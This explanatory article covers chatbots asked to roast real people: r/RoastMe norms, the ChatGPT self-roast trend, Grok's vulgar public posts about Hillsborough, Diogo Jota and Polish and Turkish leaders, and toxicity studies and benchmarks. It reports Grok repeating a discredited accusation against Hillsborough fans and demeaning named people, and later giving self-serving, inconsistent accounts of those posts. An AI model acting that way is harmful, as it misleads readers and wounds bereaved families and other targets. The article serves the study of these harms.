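# AI systems that demean real people when asked to roast them

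## What is a roast, and what changes when an AI system writes it?

A roast is a set of mocking insults about one person, offered as comedy. In the traditional American form, friends, colleagues or fellow comedians take turns insulting someone they like, who sits there and laughs along. The New York Friars Club was famous for such evenings, and the television channel Comedy Central broadcast its own. More recently, people have begun to ask chatbots, programs that answer typed requests in ordinary language, to do the insulting. The person who asks (the requester) often wants to hear about themselves, which makes the result a self-roast. But a requester can just as easily ask for a third-party roast, which is about somebody else, as users of the social network X did with its chatbot Grok in March 2026. The person the roast is about (the target) may then know nothing of it.

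### Roasting among people

In *Quid rides?*, Dynel and Poppi (2019) define a roast as a humorous interaction in which roasters aim "benevolent jibes" at someone who has willingly agreed to be the target. A roast in a club also meets two other conditions. The audience knows the genre, so nobody believes that the guest of honour is really a drunk. And the roaster is accountable for the jokes, because everybody can see who told them and a joke that goes too far has consequences for the teller.

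Strangers on the internet don't start with any of this. On the forum r/RoastMe, members post photographs of themselves for other members to insult. The forum opened in April 2015 on Reddit, a site of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators, and had more than 1.7 million subscribers by December 2019. Because its members couldn't rely on friendship, they had to write their conditions down.

On r/RoastMe, the target must agree to be roasted, be an adult, and hold up a sign with the forum's name in the photograph. Betuel reports in *The strange psychology of Reddit's r/RoastMe* that moderators review every post, want the target's whole arm in the shot, and ask for further proof when a post looks suspicious. The checks are needed because some people edit a sign into a picture of a friend, neighbour or partner who has not agreed to be roasted. This is effectively a third-party roast, and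 the moderators treat it as bad faith.

The rules also define the genre by requiring roasters to make "an audience laugh" and forbidding "hating" and "bullying". Dynel and Poppi describe a shared frame, "this is play", in which everyone understands the aggression as pretence. Allison, Bussey and Sweller, in *'I'm going to hell for laughing at this'*, say the forum has alternative norms, under which members come to accept behaviour that people ordinarily condemn. A theory from the psychologist Peter McGraw, which Betuel cites, helps explain this acceptance. Under the theory, a joke has to break some rule about how things should be and also seem harmless to the listener. A playful setting and some distance from the injury make it easier to hear the joke as harmless.

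Roasters on the forum are anonymous, so moderators provide much of the restraint that embarrassment provides in a club. They delete abuse that contains no joke and anything that wishes physical harm on the target, and they are strict about racist and transphobic remarks. Agreeing to be roasted doesn't mean accepting every kind of comment. Betuel posted her own photograph and received about 3,000 comments. When they turned nasty overnight, a moderator reminded people of the rules, though she had not asked for help.

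Members also hold back voluntarily. When a suicidal 17-year-old posted there in February 2019, the roasters refused en masse and wrote encouragement instead. Kasunic and Kaufman (2018), in *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, interviewed sixteen roasters and targets and analysed more than 9,000 posts and 230,000 comments from the summer of 2017. They found that roasters rely heavily on imagining the target's point of view. Dynel and Poppi's counts are consistent with this. They took forty of the forum's highest-rated roasts and the ten best-rated jibes in each. When the target had an unusual feature of appearance, 80% of the jibes targeted it. When the target had a visible disability or illness, 62% did, even though these targets had also volunteered. Dynel and Poppi suspect that roasters recognised the taboo and looked for something less grave.

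This evidence probably makes the forum look better than it is, because the 400 jibes are the ones that members liked best, and Dynel and Poppi set out to describe the practice as its members see it. Dynel and Poppi (2019) acknowledge in an earlier paper on the same forum, *Risum teneatis, amici?*, that the insults may still offend. Kasunic and Kaufman's interviewees had norms of safety but still worried that somebody would get hurt.

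There is also some evidence that a person's agreement to be roasted leaves little trace in the text. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) covers 152,008 replies to the forum's top 100 posts. The toxicity of a reply depended more on the comment directly above it than on earlier ones, and the same was true in ordinary discussions, where nobody had agreed to be insulted. This finding is about how hostility passes from one comment to the next, so it does not prove that the comments themselves look alike. But it is consistent with the forum's rules, which place the permission on a sign in the photograph, so a reader who saw only the insults would have to guess whether the person had agreed to them.

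### The self-roast trend

Chatbot roasts began with the genre's most harmless form. In August 2024, Instagram users started giving ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a screenshot of their own page and asking for a one-paragraph roast. The origin of the idea is unclear. TechRadar's *Instagram users are begging ChatGPT to roast their photos* traced it to an anonymous German account about books. Tech.co's *Why You Should Probably Stop Getting ChatGPT to Roast Your Instagram* traced it to a post on X by the Greek tennis player Stefanos Tsitsipas, and counted about 395,000 people who had shared their results.

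The jokes were mostly about gym selfies, clothes and holiday pictures, and TechRadar thought OpenAI's safeguards were working. Users had to ask for even this mild mockery. PetaPixel's *People are Using ChatGPT to Roast Their Instagram Profiles* describes how Kerstin Jenkins, a photographer in Hawaii, asked ChatGPT for a first impression of her page and got a diplomatic answer. When she then told it to be mean, it mocked her for trying too hard to be an "ocean influencer".

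The later form of the trend draws on ChatGPT's memory, which carries over information about a user from earlier conversations. At first the results were less personal than they looked. In a related fad, people asked ChatGPT to tell them something they did not know about themselves, which Willison (2024) compared to reading a horoscope. In late 2025, Daily Dot reported that users were asking ChatGPT for the most ridiculous question they had put to it that year, and that some got questions it had made up.

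By June 2026 the jokes were more accurate, at least for two journalists. In TechRadar's *I tried letting ChatGPT roast me*, ChatGPT called the journalist a collector of abandoned hobbies, and the journalist agreed. The article notes that a comedian who meets a stranger has only the stranger's looks and a few minutes' talk to work from, whereas a chatbot may have months of someone's routines, complaints and plans. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt*, the journalist found her roast "uncomfortably accurate", but when she asked ChatGPT to sort its criticisms into facts, assumptions and distortions, many turned out to be assumptions. The trend returned in the first days of December 2026, according to L'Italiano's *«Roast senza filtri», le tre parole da scrivere su ChatGPT* (2026) and Kumar (2026), in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*.

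An invented criticism does limited damage in a self-roast, because the target can check it against what they know of their own life, sees the text before anyone else does, and decides whether to share it. The exception is someone who seeks out insults to confirm a low opinion of themselves. The psychologist Melanie Greenberg, speaking of r/RoastMe, told Betuel that this makes the feelings worse. A chatbot that can draw on months of a person's self-doubt seems at least as capable of doing so.

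### From self-roast to third-party roast

Tom's Guide's *Everyone's asking ChatGPT to 'roast' them* advises readers to "only roast yourself". This is good advice, but nothing in the procedure enforces it. Users can upload a screenshot of someone else's page the same way they upload their own.

Once the target is someone else, it matters who does what in a roast. The requester picks the target and sets the tone, and the target bears the result. The developer trains the model and sets the rules in advance for what it will write. The platform is the service that makes the text available to others, and the audience reads it. (For Grok on X, the developer and platform belong to the same group.) In a private self-roast, the requester is both the target and the only audience. If the requester privately asks for a roast of someone else, the target has not agreed to it, though the requester may be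 the only person who ever sees the text.

On X, a user can ask Grok for a roast in the middle of a conversation, and the reply appears there for everyone to read. Some of those readers will know the target, and Betuel's experience suggests that this matters. She found it harder to have people she knew read the comments back to her than to see them under anonymous usernames. Other readers will see the reply without the request that prompted it, which was the only sign that it was comedy. Unlike the anonymous targets on r/RoastMe, the target of a public reply is also usually named, and the reply often links to their account.

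It also becomes hard to say who the roaster is when an AI system writes the roast. The person who requested it did not write the words and may not have expected them. The developer wrote rules, perhaps months earlier, without a particular target in mind. The model wrote the sentences, but it has no standing among friends to lose and no account that a moderator could ban. Kasunic and Kaufman found that human roasters habitually take the target's perspective, but nobody does this when a model writes the roast unless the developer has trained the model to do something similar.

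### How a chatbot learns to comply and to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, including insults. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so the developer trains it further. People or other models grade its answers, and the training makes highly graded answers more likely. When the graders are people, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model learns to refuse in the same way, because for certain requests, graders prefer an answer that declines.

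Developers write rules so that graders know what to prefer. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that its researchers and trainers would use them as guidelines. A developer can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which hold until someone asks for something different. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law. The policy against abuse ranks lower, and OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks to be roasted, in which case the model should generally set the policy aside and comply. This is sensible for a self-roast because the person waiving the policy is the one it protects. In a third-party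 roast, the requester would be waiving someone else's protection. A model that has learned only that a request for a roast suspends the policy will not distinguish between the two cases.

Models do learn lessons that their developers did not intend. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation. Another reason it gives is that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. A chatbot also rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to the text afterwards. A moderator on r/RoastMe can hold back a suspicious post and demand a better photograph, but a chatbot that receives a screenshot and a request for a roast has at most the requester's word for whose page it is, and often the requester doesn't say.

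### Teasing, demeaning content and false allegations

Teasing, demeaning content and false allegations raise different problems in a roast. Teasing picks on something the target has chosen or could cheerfully admit, such as a neglected hobby or an over-arranged Instagram page. Demeaning content treats the target as worth less than other people, as sexual insults, slurs and mockery of a disability do. A false allegation is an untrue statement about the target that a reader could take for fact, such as a claim that they committed a crime. The last two can occur separately, since an insult can demean without containing anything false and a false allegation can be polite. A single roast may contain all three, which is one reason why people arguing about whether roasts are acceptable often have different things in mind.

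Whether a joke teases or demeans depends partly on the setting. Volunteers in the research behind The Conversation's *Seven ways that banter can become bullying* put several topics off limits for banter, including a person's family, appearance, self-harm, someone who has died, and homophobic or racial slurs. Yet appearance is the main subject on r/RoastMe, where targets submit photos of themselves to be roasted. Agreement can apparently make an off-limits topic acceptable, but not every topic, since the forum's moderators bar racist remarks and remarks about suicide even when the target is willing. The moderators are not entirely consistent, because the one who explained this policy to Betuel also recalled with amusement the terrorist jokes he had received for being half Lebanese.

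Making things up is part of roasting, so the effect of a false allegation depends heavily on whether the audience knows the genre. In Dynel and Poppi's sample, 121 of the 400 jibes gave the target a trait that nothing in the photograph or the accompanying text supported, and 79 of those concerned the target's personality. One jibe they discuss portrayed a man as a molester because he had posed with video game controllers. The man was anonymous and had asked to be roasted, and every reader could see that the controllers were the only evidence. If a chatbot that people also use to look up facts made the same joke in a public reply, next to the target's full name, some people would believe it.

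## What happened when people asked Grok to roast others in public?

In early March 2026, users of X started asking Grok to be "vulgar" about people, football clubs and religions, and Grok posted its answers in the same public threads. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. By 9 March, the British government had condemned the posts, two football clubs had complained, and the posts had prompted a question in Parliament. Grok had also insulted the leaders of Turkey and Poland in July 2025.

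### The roasts of politicians

Some of the March roasts were about public figures, who have to put up with more criticism than private people do. Grok roasted Musk, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. Musk welcomed the results. On 7 March he posted "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe" (quoted the next day in Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, Sky News).

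Musk had less to fear from these roasts than anyone else Grok targeted. He controlled Grok's developer and X, so he could have had a reply deleted or stopped the replies altogether. Netanyahu and Starmer had not agreed to be roasted and had no such control, although Starmer's government had threatened X with a ban two months earlier over sexualised images.

Musk's slogan is also odd for a roast, since it encourages people to believe invented insults. This mattered little for a crude joke about a prime minister, whose record anyone can look up, but much more once users asked for roasts about football.

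### The football posts

Over the weekend of 7 and 8 March, users got Grok to write taunts about disasters in which a football club's fans or players died. Some British football supporters chant such taunts at their rivals. This is known as tragedy chanting, and the Crown Prosecution Service has been prosecuting people for it in England and Wales.

The reply that caused the most anger was about Hillsborough, the Sheffield stadium where a crush in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool fans. Grok blamed Liverpool's supporters for the disaster and insulted the city. The police blamed the supporters at the time, and bereaved families campaigned for decades to overturn that account. A court quashed the original verdicts of accidental death in 2012, and in April 2016 new inquests concluded that the deaths were unlawful killings and that the fans were not responsible. Grok was therefore repeating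 a real accusation ten years after the inquests rejected it, rather than inventing an absurd one for comic effect.

Other posts were about the 1985 Heysel Stadium disaster, in which 39 people died, most of them supporters of the Italian club Juventus, and the death of Liverpool forward Diogo Jota in a car crash in Spain in July 2025. Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* (2026) lists both among the subjects of the "explicit and derogatory" replies. Grok also mocked the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. When an account with Celtic branding asked for something vulgar about Rangers, the club's Glasgow rival, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster.

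It is not always clear how much of this the requesters supplied. In Jota's case, Gulf News' *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts* reports that the request called Jota the killer of his brother, who had died in the same crash. Grok could have rejected the premise, or declined to joke about a man who had been dead for eight months, but it wrote the roast. Grok may have brought up the Munich crash unprompted. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* says that the user asked for a vulgar attack on Manchester United and that Grok's answer referred to the crash. Harris describes the Rangers request in much the same way, but quotes only a few words of it, so the user may have mentioned the disaster. If Grok did bring up the deaths unprompted in these two posts, a filter that checks requests for the names of disasters would have missed them.

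Sky News also analysed Grok's public replies more widely and found profane and racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism. These posts are not roasts in the usual sense because they target religions rather than people, but they do suggest that the request for vulgarity worked on very different subjects. Harris does not say how many replies Sky News examined or how many requests Grok refused, so it is unclear how often Grok wrote such posts.

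### Why posts about fans and the dead concern identifiable people

A roast of "Liverpool fans" names nobody, and a dead man can't read what Grok writes about him, so one could conclude that these posts had no target. That would be right for most jokes about a club's supporters, because the group is so large that nobody in it has reason to feel singled out.

Hillsborough is different because the accusation is about one crowd on one afternoon, and the families and neighbours of the people in that crowd know who was there. Saying that the supporters caused the disaster accuses each survivor of helping to kill the people beside them. Ian Byrne, a Liverpool member of Parliament who was at Hillsborough, was among those who reacted to the posts. The bereaved are just as easy to identify, since the names of the 97 are public and many of their relatives spent years campaigning under their own names.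 The reply repeated the story that these relatives had gone to court to disprove.

The Jota post reached a much smaller group. Jota's parents lost two sons in the crash, and the roast repeated an accusation that one son had killed the other. The requester didn't name the parents, but they could still read the post.

This reasoning is weaker for Munich because few survivors are still alive, although the players' families are. It also depends on what a post said. The false claim about Hillsborough accuses living people of something, while a tasteless remark about a disaster may upset the bereaved without making any claim about them.

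### The removals, and Grok's replies about its own posts

Liverpool and Manchester United both complained to X. X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, but Inside World Football found others still visible on 9 March. Harris noticed that Grok no longer answered some requests containing the word "vulgar", and thought somebody might have programmed it not to respond to certain terms. X had announced no change to its safeguards. If there was a block on particular words, it would have been quick to add and easy to get round, because a user can reword the request.

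A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and contrary to British values. The spokesperson said the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share generated content. Sky News reported that X's safety teams were urgently investigating. X and xAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to its article *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026).

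X answered in public the next day only because one of its executives was already due before a committee of MPs to discuss foreign disinformation. The transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), records a single exchange about the posts. Emily Thornberry, the committee's chair, raised the messages about Hillsborough. Wifredo Fernández of X replied that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses", that X had "actioned" the posts under its policies, and that engineers were investigating so that it would not happen again. Thornberry then moved on to another topic, and nobody asked what "actioned" meant, how many posts there had been, or why Grok had written them.

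Earlier in the hearing, Thornberry had complained that her committee could hardly find anyone at X in Britain to talk to, and that one of its contacts sounded like a bot. Fernández said X had staff in the country and a colleague was temporarily away. A football club or a national broadcaster can get a post deleted through its own contacts or by publishing a story. A bereaved relative would probably have found it even harder than the committee did to reach a person at X.

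Meanwhile, Grok was replying to users who objected to the posts. In one reply about the Hillsborough post, it stated that "This doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law", because football fans are not a protected group. After a reference to the prosecutions for tragedy chanting, it called the post an AI's "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter". The two defences don't fit together well, because the first defends the post as lawful speech, while the second comes close to disowning it as something a user ordered and nobody should take seriously. Neither addresses the fact that the claim about the supporters was false. The first also answers a narrower question than people were asking, since the prosecutions show that mocking the dead of a football disaster can be an offence whether or not fans are a protected group.

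Both replies are poor evidence of why the model wrote the post, because a chatbot asked to explain an earlier post generates a plausible answer that can change with the wording of the question. The replies also don't state xAI's position, but they appeared on Grok's official account, where an upset reader could easily have taken them for the company's view.

### Turkey and Poland in July 2025

xAI had already had to clean up after Grok eight months earlier. Over the first weekend of July 2025, the company updated the chatbot, and the technology site The Verge reported that its new instructions told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and insulting politicians in several languages.

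Most of the Polish posts were about the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, recorded replies that called him a traitor and included crude sexual insults. X users viewed one of them more than 880,000 times before it was deleted. Law and Justice, the main opposition party, regularly accuses Tusk of serving Germany, so Grok was mixing obscenity with a partisan allegation. Grok also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from Law and Justice.

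Another reply concerned a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the 1980s, which his wife, Małgorzata, later discussed in a book. A user asked Grok to describe the crisis in the style of a gangster film, and Grok's reply directed sexual insults at both of them. This is the closest of the Polish posts to a third-party roast, and it shows that a roast of a politician can also demean someone who holds no office. Not all of the July posts were roasts, since the reply about Morawiecki answered questions about him.

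In Turkey, Grok gave offensive replies about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic, and about religious values, reportedly when users asked it certain questions in Turkish. On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts, and that prosecutors opened an investigation under laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. The transport minister said Turkey had not banned Grok outright but would if necessary, and Grok was still available there when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) appeared a few days later.

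The Turkish case is weak evidence of how abusive the posts were, because a Turkish court might well have blocked a chatbot for political criticism too. Critics say the government uses these laws to stifle dissent, while the government says they protect the dignity of the president's office. Global Voices reports that a journalist was fined that same month over social media posts that a court found insulting to the president.

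Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's minister for digital affairs, sent a complaint about Grok to the European Commission on 9 July. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his letter, in which he asked the Commission to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports that he said he was "disgusted", blamed Musk for lifting restrictions on Grok and warned that Poland could ban X.

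Grok's account gave mixed messages in July as well. It posted a statement that xAI was removing "inappropriate" posts and had acted to ban hate speech. But Grok told a Polish fact-checker that it "tells the truth without beating around the bush" and that Musk's update had made it more right-wing. When Global Voices asked about the Turkish ruling, Grok replied that it was "not sweating it too much" and that its makers were probably in talks with X.

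The July outbursts began within days of the update and covered several countries and subjects, which suggests that the update played a large part. But users were also inviting offensive replies, as the gangster-film request shows, and nobody has published a test of the same requests with and without the new instruction. No similar change was reported in March 2026. The new element then was a form of request that users had found and were copying from one another.

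### What is still on record

Many of the posts have since disappeared, and the evidence for them is uneven. The best confirmation of the football posts is Fernández's admission to MPs, because X had strong reason to dispute the reports if they were wrong. The admission doesn't confirm the wording of any particular post, which has to be taken from journalists who read the posts while they were still up, chiefly Harris. Reuters could not immediately verify the video that Sky News had published. The Polish posts are better documented, because Notes from Poland reproduced the text of the gangster-film reply, dated 8 July 2025, and noted how many views some of the others had.

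The public record of these roasts is incomplete, though a database entry can make it look fuller. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a summary written by an AI system, describes the post about Jota as defamation, but no court has made such a finding. The roasts of Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer are less well documented than the football posts, which, along with the posts about religion, were the subject of most British coverage. There is no public count of how many people asked Grok for a vulgar roast in March, or how many it refused.

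### What became of the complaints by late 2026

In Britain, X has not published any findings from the investigation that Fernández described. The media regulator, Ofcom, knew about the football posts in March, but its inquiry into Grok arose from sexualised deepfakes, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) explains. In October, Ofcom (2026) also reported that X had become faster at reviewing users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content, but it still had concerns about how effectively X took illegal posts down. Ofcom's work on these complaints may help the people attacked in the posts about Islam and Hinduism. It is less clear that it would help a Hillsborough family, whose complaint is about a falsehood and the mockery of their dead.

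Poland's letter has had no publicly known result of its own. The Commission opened an investigation of Grok, but it centred on sexualised images and was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Act requires X to identify and reduce the risks that its service creates. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual risk reports and that none of them assessed Grok. Insults to a prime minister are a more contested kind of harm than sexual images of children. Vergnolle argues that if regulators can't enforce the law over such images, whose illegality is least in doubt, they will struggle with more contested harms.

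In September 2025 a Turkish court went beyond the country's partial block and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, citing national security and public order. The order had not taken effect when Nazli (2025) reported it on 11 September in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, and it is the latest known step in the case. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, filed a criminal complaint over a roast of her.

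## How often do chatbots write insults about people on request?

There is no published figure for how often chatbots comply when someone asks them to roast another person. The posts of July 2025 and March 2026 prove that Grok can write abusive roasts, but journalists reported them because they were bad, so they don't show what usually happens. Other evidence comes from researchers who sampled Grok's public replies on X, and from benchmarks, which measure how often many models give bad answers to the same prepared requests.

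Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, flagged about one in 1,100 of Grok's public replies as toxic. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm, Grok 4.1 gave an unsafe answer 31% of the time. The figures are compatible because most people on X ask Grok ordinary questions, whereas the people who write safety benchmarks look for requests that a model might handle badly. A compliance rate for roasts would have to be a share of the requests for roasts, which nobody has counted.

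### Toxic replies in a sample of a million posts

Migliarini and colleagues collected 182,707 conversation threads from X, containing 1,098,394 posts by users and Grok, from March to early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of abuse. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, labelling 150 obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It found no threats and no identity attacks, which are abuse based on race, religion or a similar trait.

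The count of 63 insults from Grok, about one in every 6,500 replies, is almost certainly too low because of how the researchers' program labelled replies. It labelled only replies that scored above 0.9 for general toxicity. It then checked for obscenity before insults and gave each reply only the first label that fitted. An insult full of swear words, like the vulgar roasts of March 2026, would therefore have counted as obscene. The count of zero identity attacks may also be too low, because the program checked for those last.

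The total of 366 has errors in both directions. Some of the profanity was harmless. For example, Migliarini and colleagues reproduce a profane translation of a message of sympathy about heavy rain in Nepal. In their example of an insult, Grok calls the user it is answering a rude name in an otherwise factual reply about a government web page. This is abusive, but it isn't a roast of a third party, and the labels don't show who was insulted.

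The classifier could also miss mockery that contains no swearing. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that standard classifiers struggle with sarcasm. A calmly worded joke about a dead footballer might get a low score. So might a false allegation, such as Grok's claim that Liverpool supporters caused the Hillsborough disaster, if it were worded politely.

A better classifier would solve only part of this problem, because people disagree about what counts as abuse. *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) collected more than 26,000 responses from members of the public and found that people differed in what they perceived as harassment. A classifier that is given only the chatbot's reply also can't distinguish a roast of the user from a roast of someone else.

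July 2025 is a useful check on the method because Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks that month, yet the classifier found no identity attacks in the whole sample. This may be partly because of the order of the labels or because xAI was deleting posts. Migliarini and colleagues also halved their sampling rate in July, to about 150 conversations in each six-hour period, while they adjusted their software. The seven languages they list for the classifier don't include Polish, the language of the insults about Donald Tusk.

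Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a "conservative lower bound" because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) saved a sample of Grok's replies soon after they appeared and found that 15% were gone 48 hours later. For most of the missing replies they checked by hand, the request was gone too.

Most of the missing replies were probably harmless, but even a few abusive ones would change a figure as small as 0.09% a lot. If one in a hundred of the missing replies was abusive, those alone would make up 0.15% of all replies, more than Migliarini and colleagues found in total.

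Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 13,000 Grok replies an hour, or 2.2 million a week, in the autumn of 2025. If the 0.09% rate from the other sample also held for these replies, the classifier would have flagged about 2,000 a week and labelled some 340 of them insults.

Three annotators also read all 366 flagged replies to see what led to them. They found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. The failures tended to occur when the user had asked for a particular style or was already hostile, and Grok adopted that style or hostility. Requests about style can therefore weaken safeguards that mostly hold against direct abuse. But the annotators read only flagged replies, so their review can't show how often Grok handles such requests harmlessly.

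### What people ask Grok to do

A share of all replies can't be converted into a compliance rate without knowing how many people asked for roasts. Mei and colleagues come closest to showing what users generally want from Grok. They sampled about 500 English-language conversations a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025, for a total of 41,735 interactions. A language model sorted the requests into eleven categories, and a request could fall into more than one. About 51% of the interactions involved looking for information, 21.7% involved checking facts, and 12.4% were creative requests.

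None of the eleven categories in the study by Mei and colleagues is for roasts or mockery, so it gives no count of either. A request for a roast would probably count as creative, but that category also includes any request to analyse an image or a video, and its examples range from recipes to emoji puzzles. Some users asked Grok to answer a politician's post in the style of Donald Trump, which could easily produce mockery. Others asked it to judge their personality from their posting history, which is close to asking for a roast of themselves.

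The study's best-known figure is that Grok replied to 62% of the posts that mentioned it. This includes any replies in which Grok declined a request, so it isn't the share of requests Grok agreed to. The unanswered posts are poor evidence of refusal, because Mei and colleagues don't establish why they got no reply. They do note that X limited how much people without a paid subscription could use Grok.

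The study also sorts interactions by the role Grok played in them. One of the ten roles, "adversary", accounts for 12.2% of interactions. It covers conversations in which Grok and a user took opposing positions, so the figure does not measure how often Grok insulted people. Grok often defended a factual claim in these exchanges, and sometimes apologised when a user showed that it was wrong.

The closest thing to a third-party roast in the study falls under another role, "platform guardian". Some users asked Grok to reproach a person who had posted hate speech or other toxic remarks, and Mei and colleagues say that Grok "typically obliges". This is their only observation about how readily Grok criticises someone on request, and they give no figure for it. The target has not agreed to the rebuke but has prompted it by posting the remarks, and a rebuke needn't be funny or demeaning.

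Mei and colleagues reasonably left out roasts, since they set out to study everyday use and say that extreme uses need separate attention.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports how many requests were for humour but doesn't count roasts separately. The study covers 169,137 pairs of requests and replies, in many languages, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. A language model assigned each request a single purpose and classed 9.9% of them, or about 16,700, as humour. This category includes memes and ordinary jokes as well as roasts, and one of the examples is a user who asks for a roast based on their own posts.

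They also report that a language model labelled 0.4% of requests, or about 680, as harassment. This label describes the user's message, not Grok's reply, and it also covers people insulting Grok. Each request had only one label, so a request for an abusive roast of a third party could have been labelled either humour or harassment, depending on how the model interpreted it. Two research assistants labelled 500 of the pairs as a check. Their agreement with each other was substantial but far from perfect, so some requests are hard even for people to classify.

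Without a count of roast requests, the 0.09% toxicity rate found by Migliarini and colleagues is compatible with almost any compliance rate. If every reply they flagged answered a roast request, and one request in a thousand was for a roast, then Grok produced toxic language in response to about 90% of roast requests. If one request in ten was for a roast, which is roughly the share of all humour in the sample by Bobek and colleagues, the figure would be less than 1%.

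### How many people see a typical reply

Most of Grok's replies get few views. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues found again after 48 hours had 20 views or fewer, and three quarters had no likes. The posts that started the same conversations had a median of 39,304 views. Bobek and colleagues report a median of 44 views for Grok's replies. A typical roast of a third party on X may therefore be almost as private as one in a chat window, except that the target may be in the conversation and see it.

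The median doesn't show how widely the most-viewed replies spread, though. The mean in the study by Mei and colleagues was 147 views, about seven times the median, because a small number of replies reached far more people. At least one of the insults about Tusk also had a huge audience. Jokes may also reach more people than other replies. Bobek and colleagues found that half of the humour requests came within about 16 minutes of the post they concerned, compared with about six hours for fact-checking requests. A roast posted that early can reach people who are still reading the conversation.

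### Private chats and newer requests

All three samples end before December 2025, so they don't cover March 2026, when users copied requests for vulgar roasts from one another. The copying could have raised both the number of abusive roasts and the share of requests that succeeded. xAI has also changed Grok's model since then, so even a perfect count from 2025 would be a poor guide to its current behaviour.

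The three studies also cover only public replies by one chatbot. Most of the roasts in the ChatGPT trend began in private conversations, and outsiders see them only if the requester shares a screenshot. People probably share the funny ones but not the cruel ones, at least when those are about a colleague or a former partner. Researchers have published collections of private chats, but the largest that Migliarini and colleagues list, WildChat, consists of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

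### Benchmarks of harassment and defamation

A benchmark avoids some of these problems because its makers know how many requests they sent and can see every refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), an early attempt to cover such requests in detail, has 44 categories of unsafe request, with separate ones for personal insults, libel and harassment. Its example of a personal insult asks for a cruel joke about a disabled colleague, which is effectively a third-party roast. But the colleague is anonymous, so the request doesn't test whether a model would hold back over a real person whom readers could identify.

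*SSP-Bench* compared newer models and found large differences between developers. The share of unsafe answers was 44.5% for Gemini 3, about 31% for both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, 6.8% for Claude 4.5 and 3.1% for GPT-5. These figures combine nine categories of harm, and rates can vary widely between categories. Grok 4.1's rate ranged from 16% in one category to 47% in another. The totals therefore don't show whether Gemini 3 is more likely than Grok to roast a stranger.

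*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection on harassment, gathered more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models, including 3,994 classed as harassment and defamation. It examines how severe and varied the texts are. Because its tasks were set up so that models would produce harmful texts, the 3,994 texts don't show how often models comply with requests for insults.

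Every model that Ma and colleagues tested could produce harmful material in all 15 of their categories, so low rates elsewhere probably don't mean that a model is unable to write abuse. In the harassment examples they describe, Grok used hostile icons, DeepSeek gave step-by-step instructions, and Kimi invented realistic personal details. For a roast, the invented details may be the most worrying, because a reader could take them for facts. But the models made up these scenarios themselves, so the collection doesn't test how they treat real people.

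Some developers test what their models say about private individuals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly available model, describes a user who looks up a real person and gets damaging false information. In one test, the model almost always rejected a request's false assumption that a lawsuit had taken place, except in a language with little training text. In another test, it mostly refused to produce biographical details about private people, though results varied with the language and the name. These results are encouraging, but the user in these tests wants accurate information, while someone who asks for a roast expects exaggeration and may welcome false claims, such as an invented lawsuit.

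*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for moderation tools that check conversations against a written policy, mentions roasts by name. One of its defamation scenarios is a comic monologue about a public figure that mixes jokes with factual claims. This is hard to moderate because the tool has to work out which statements the audience will believe. But it is one scenario among many, the benchmark gives no separate rate for it, and it concerns a public figure rather than a private person.

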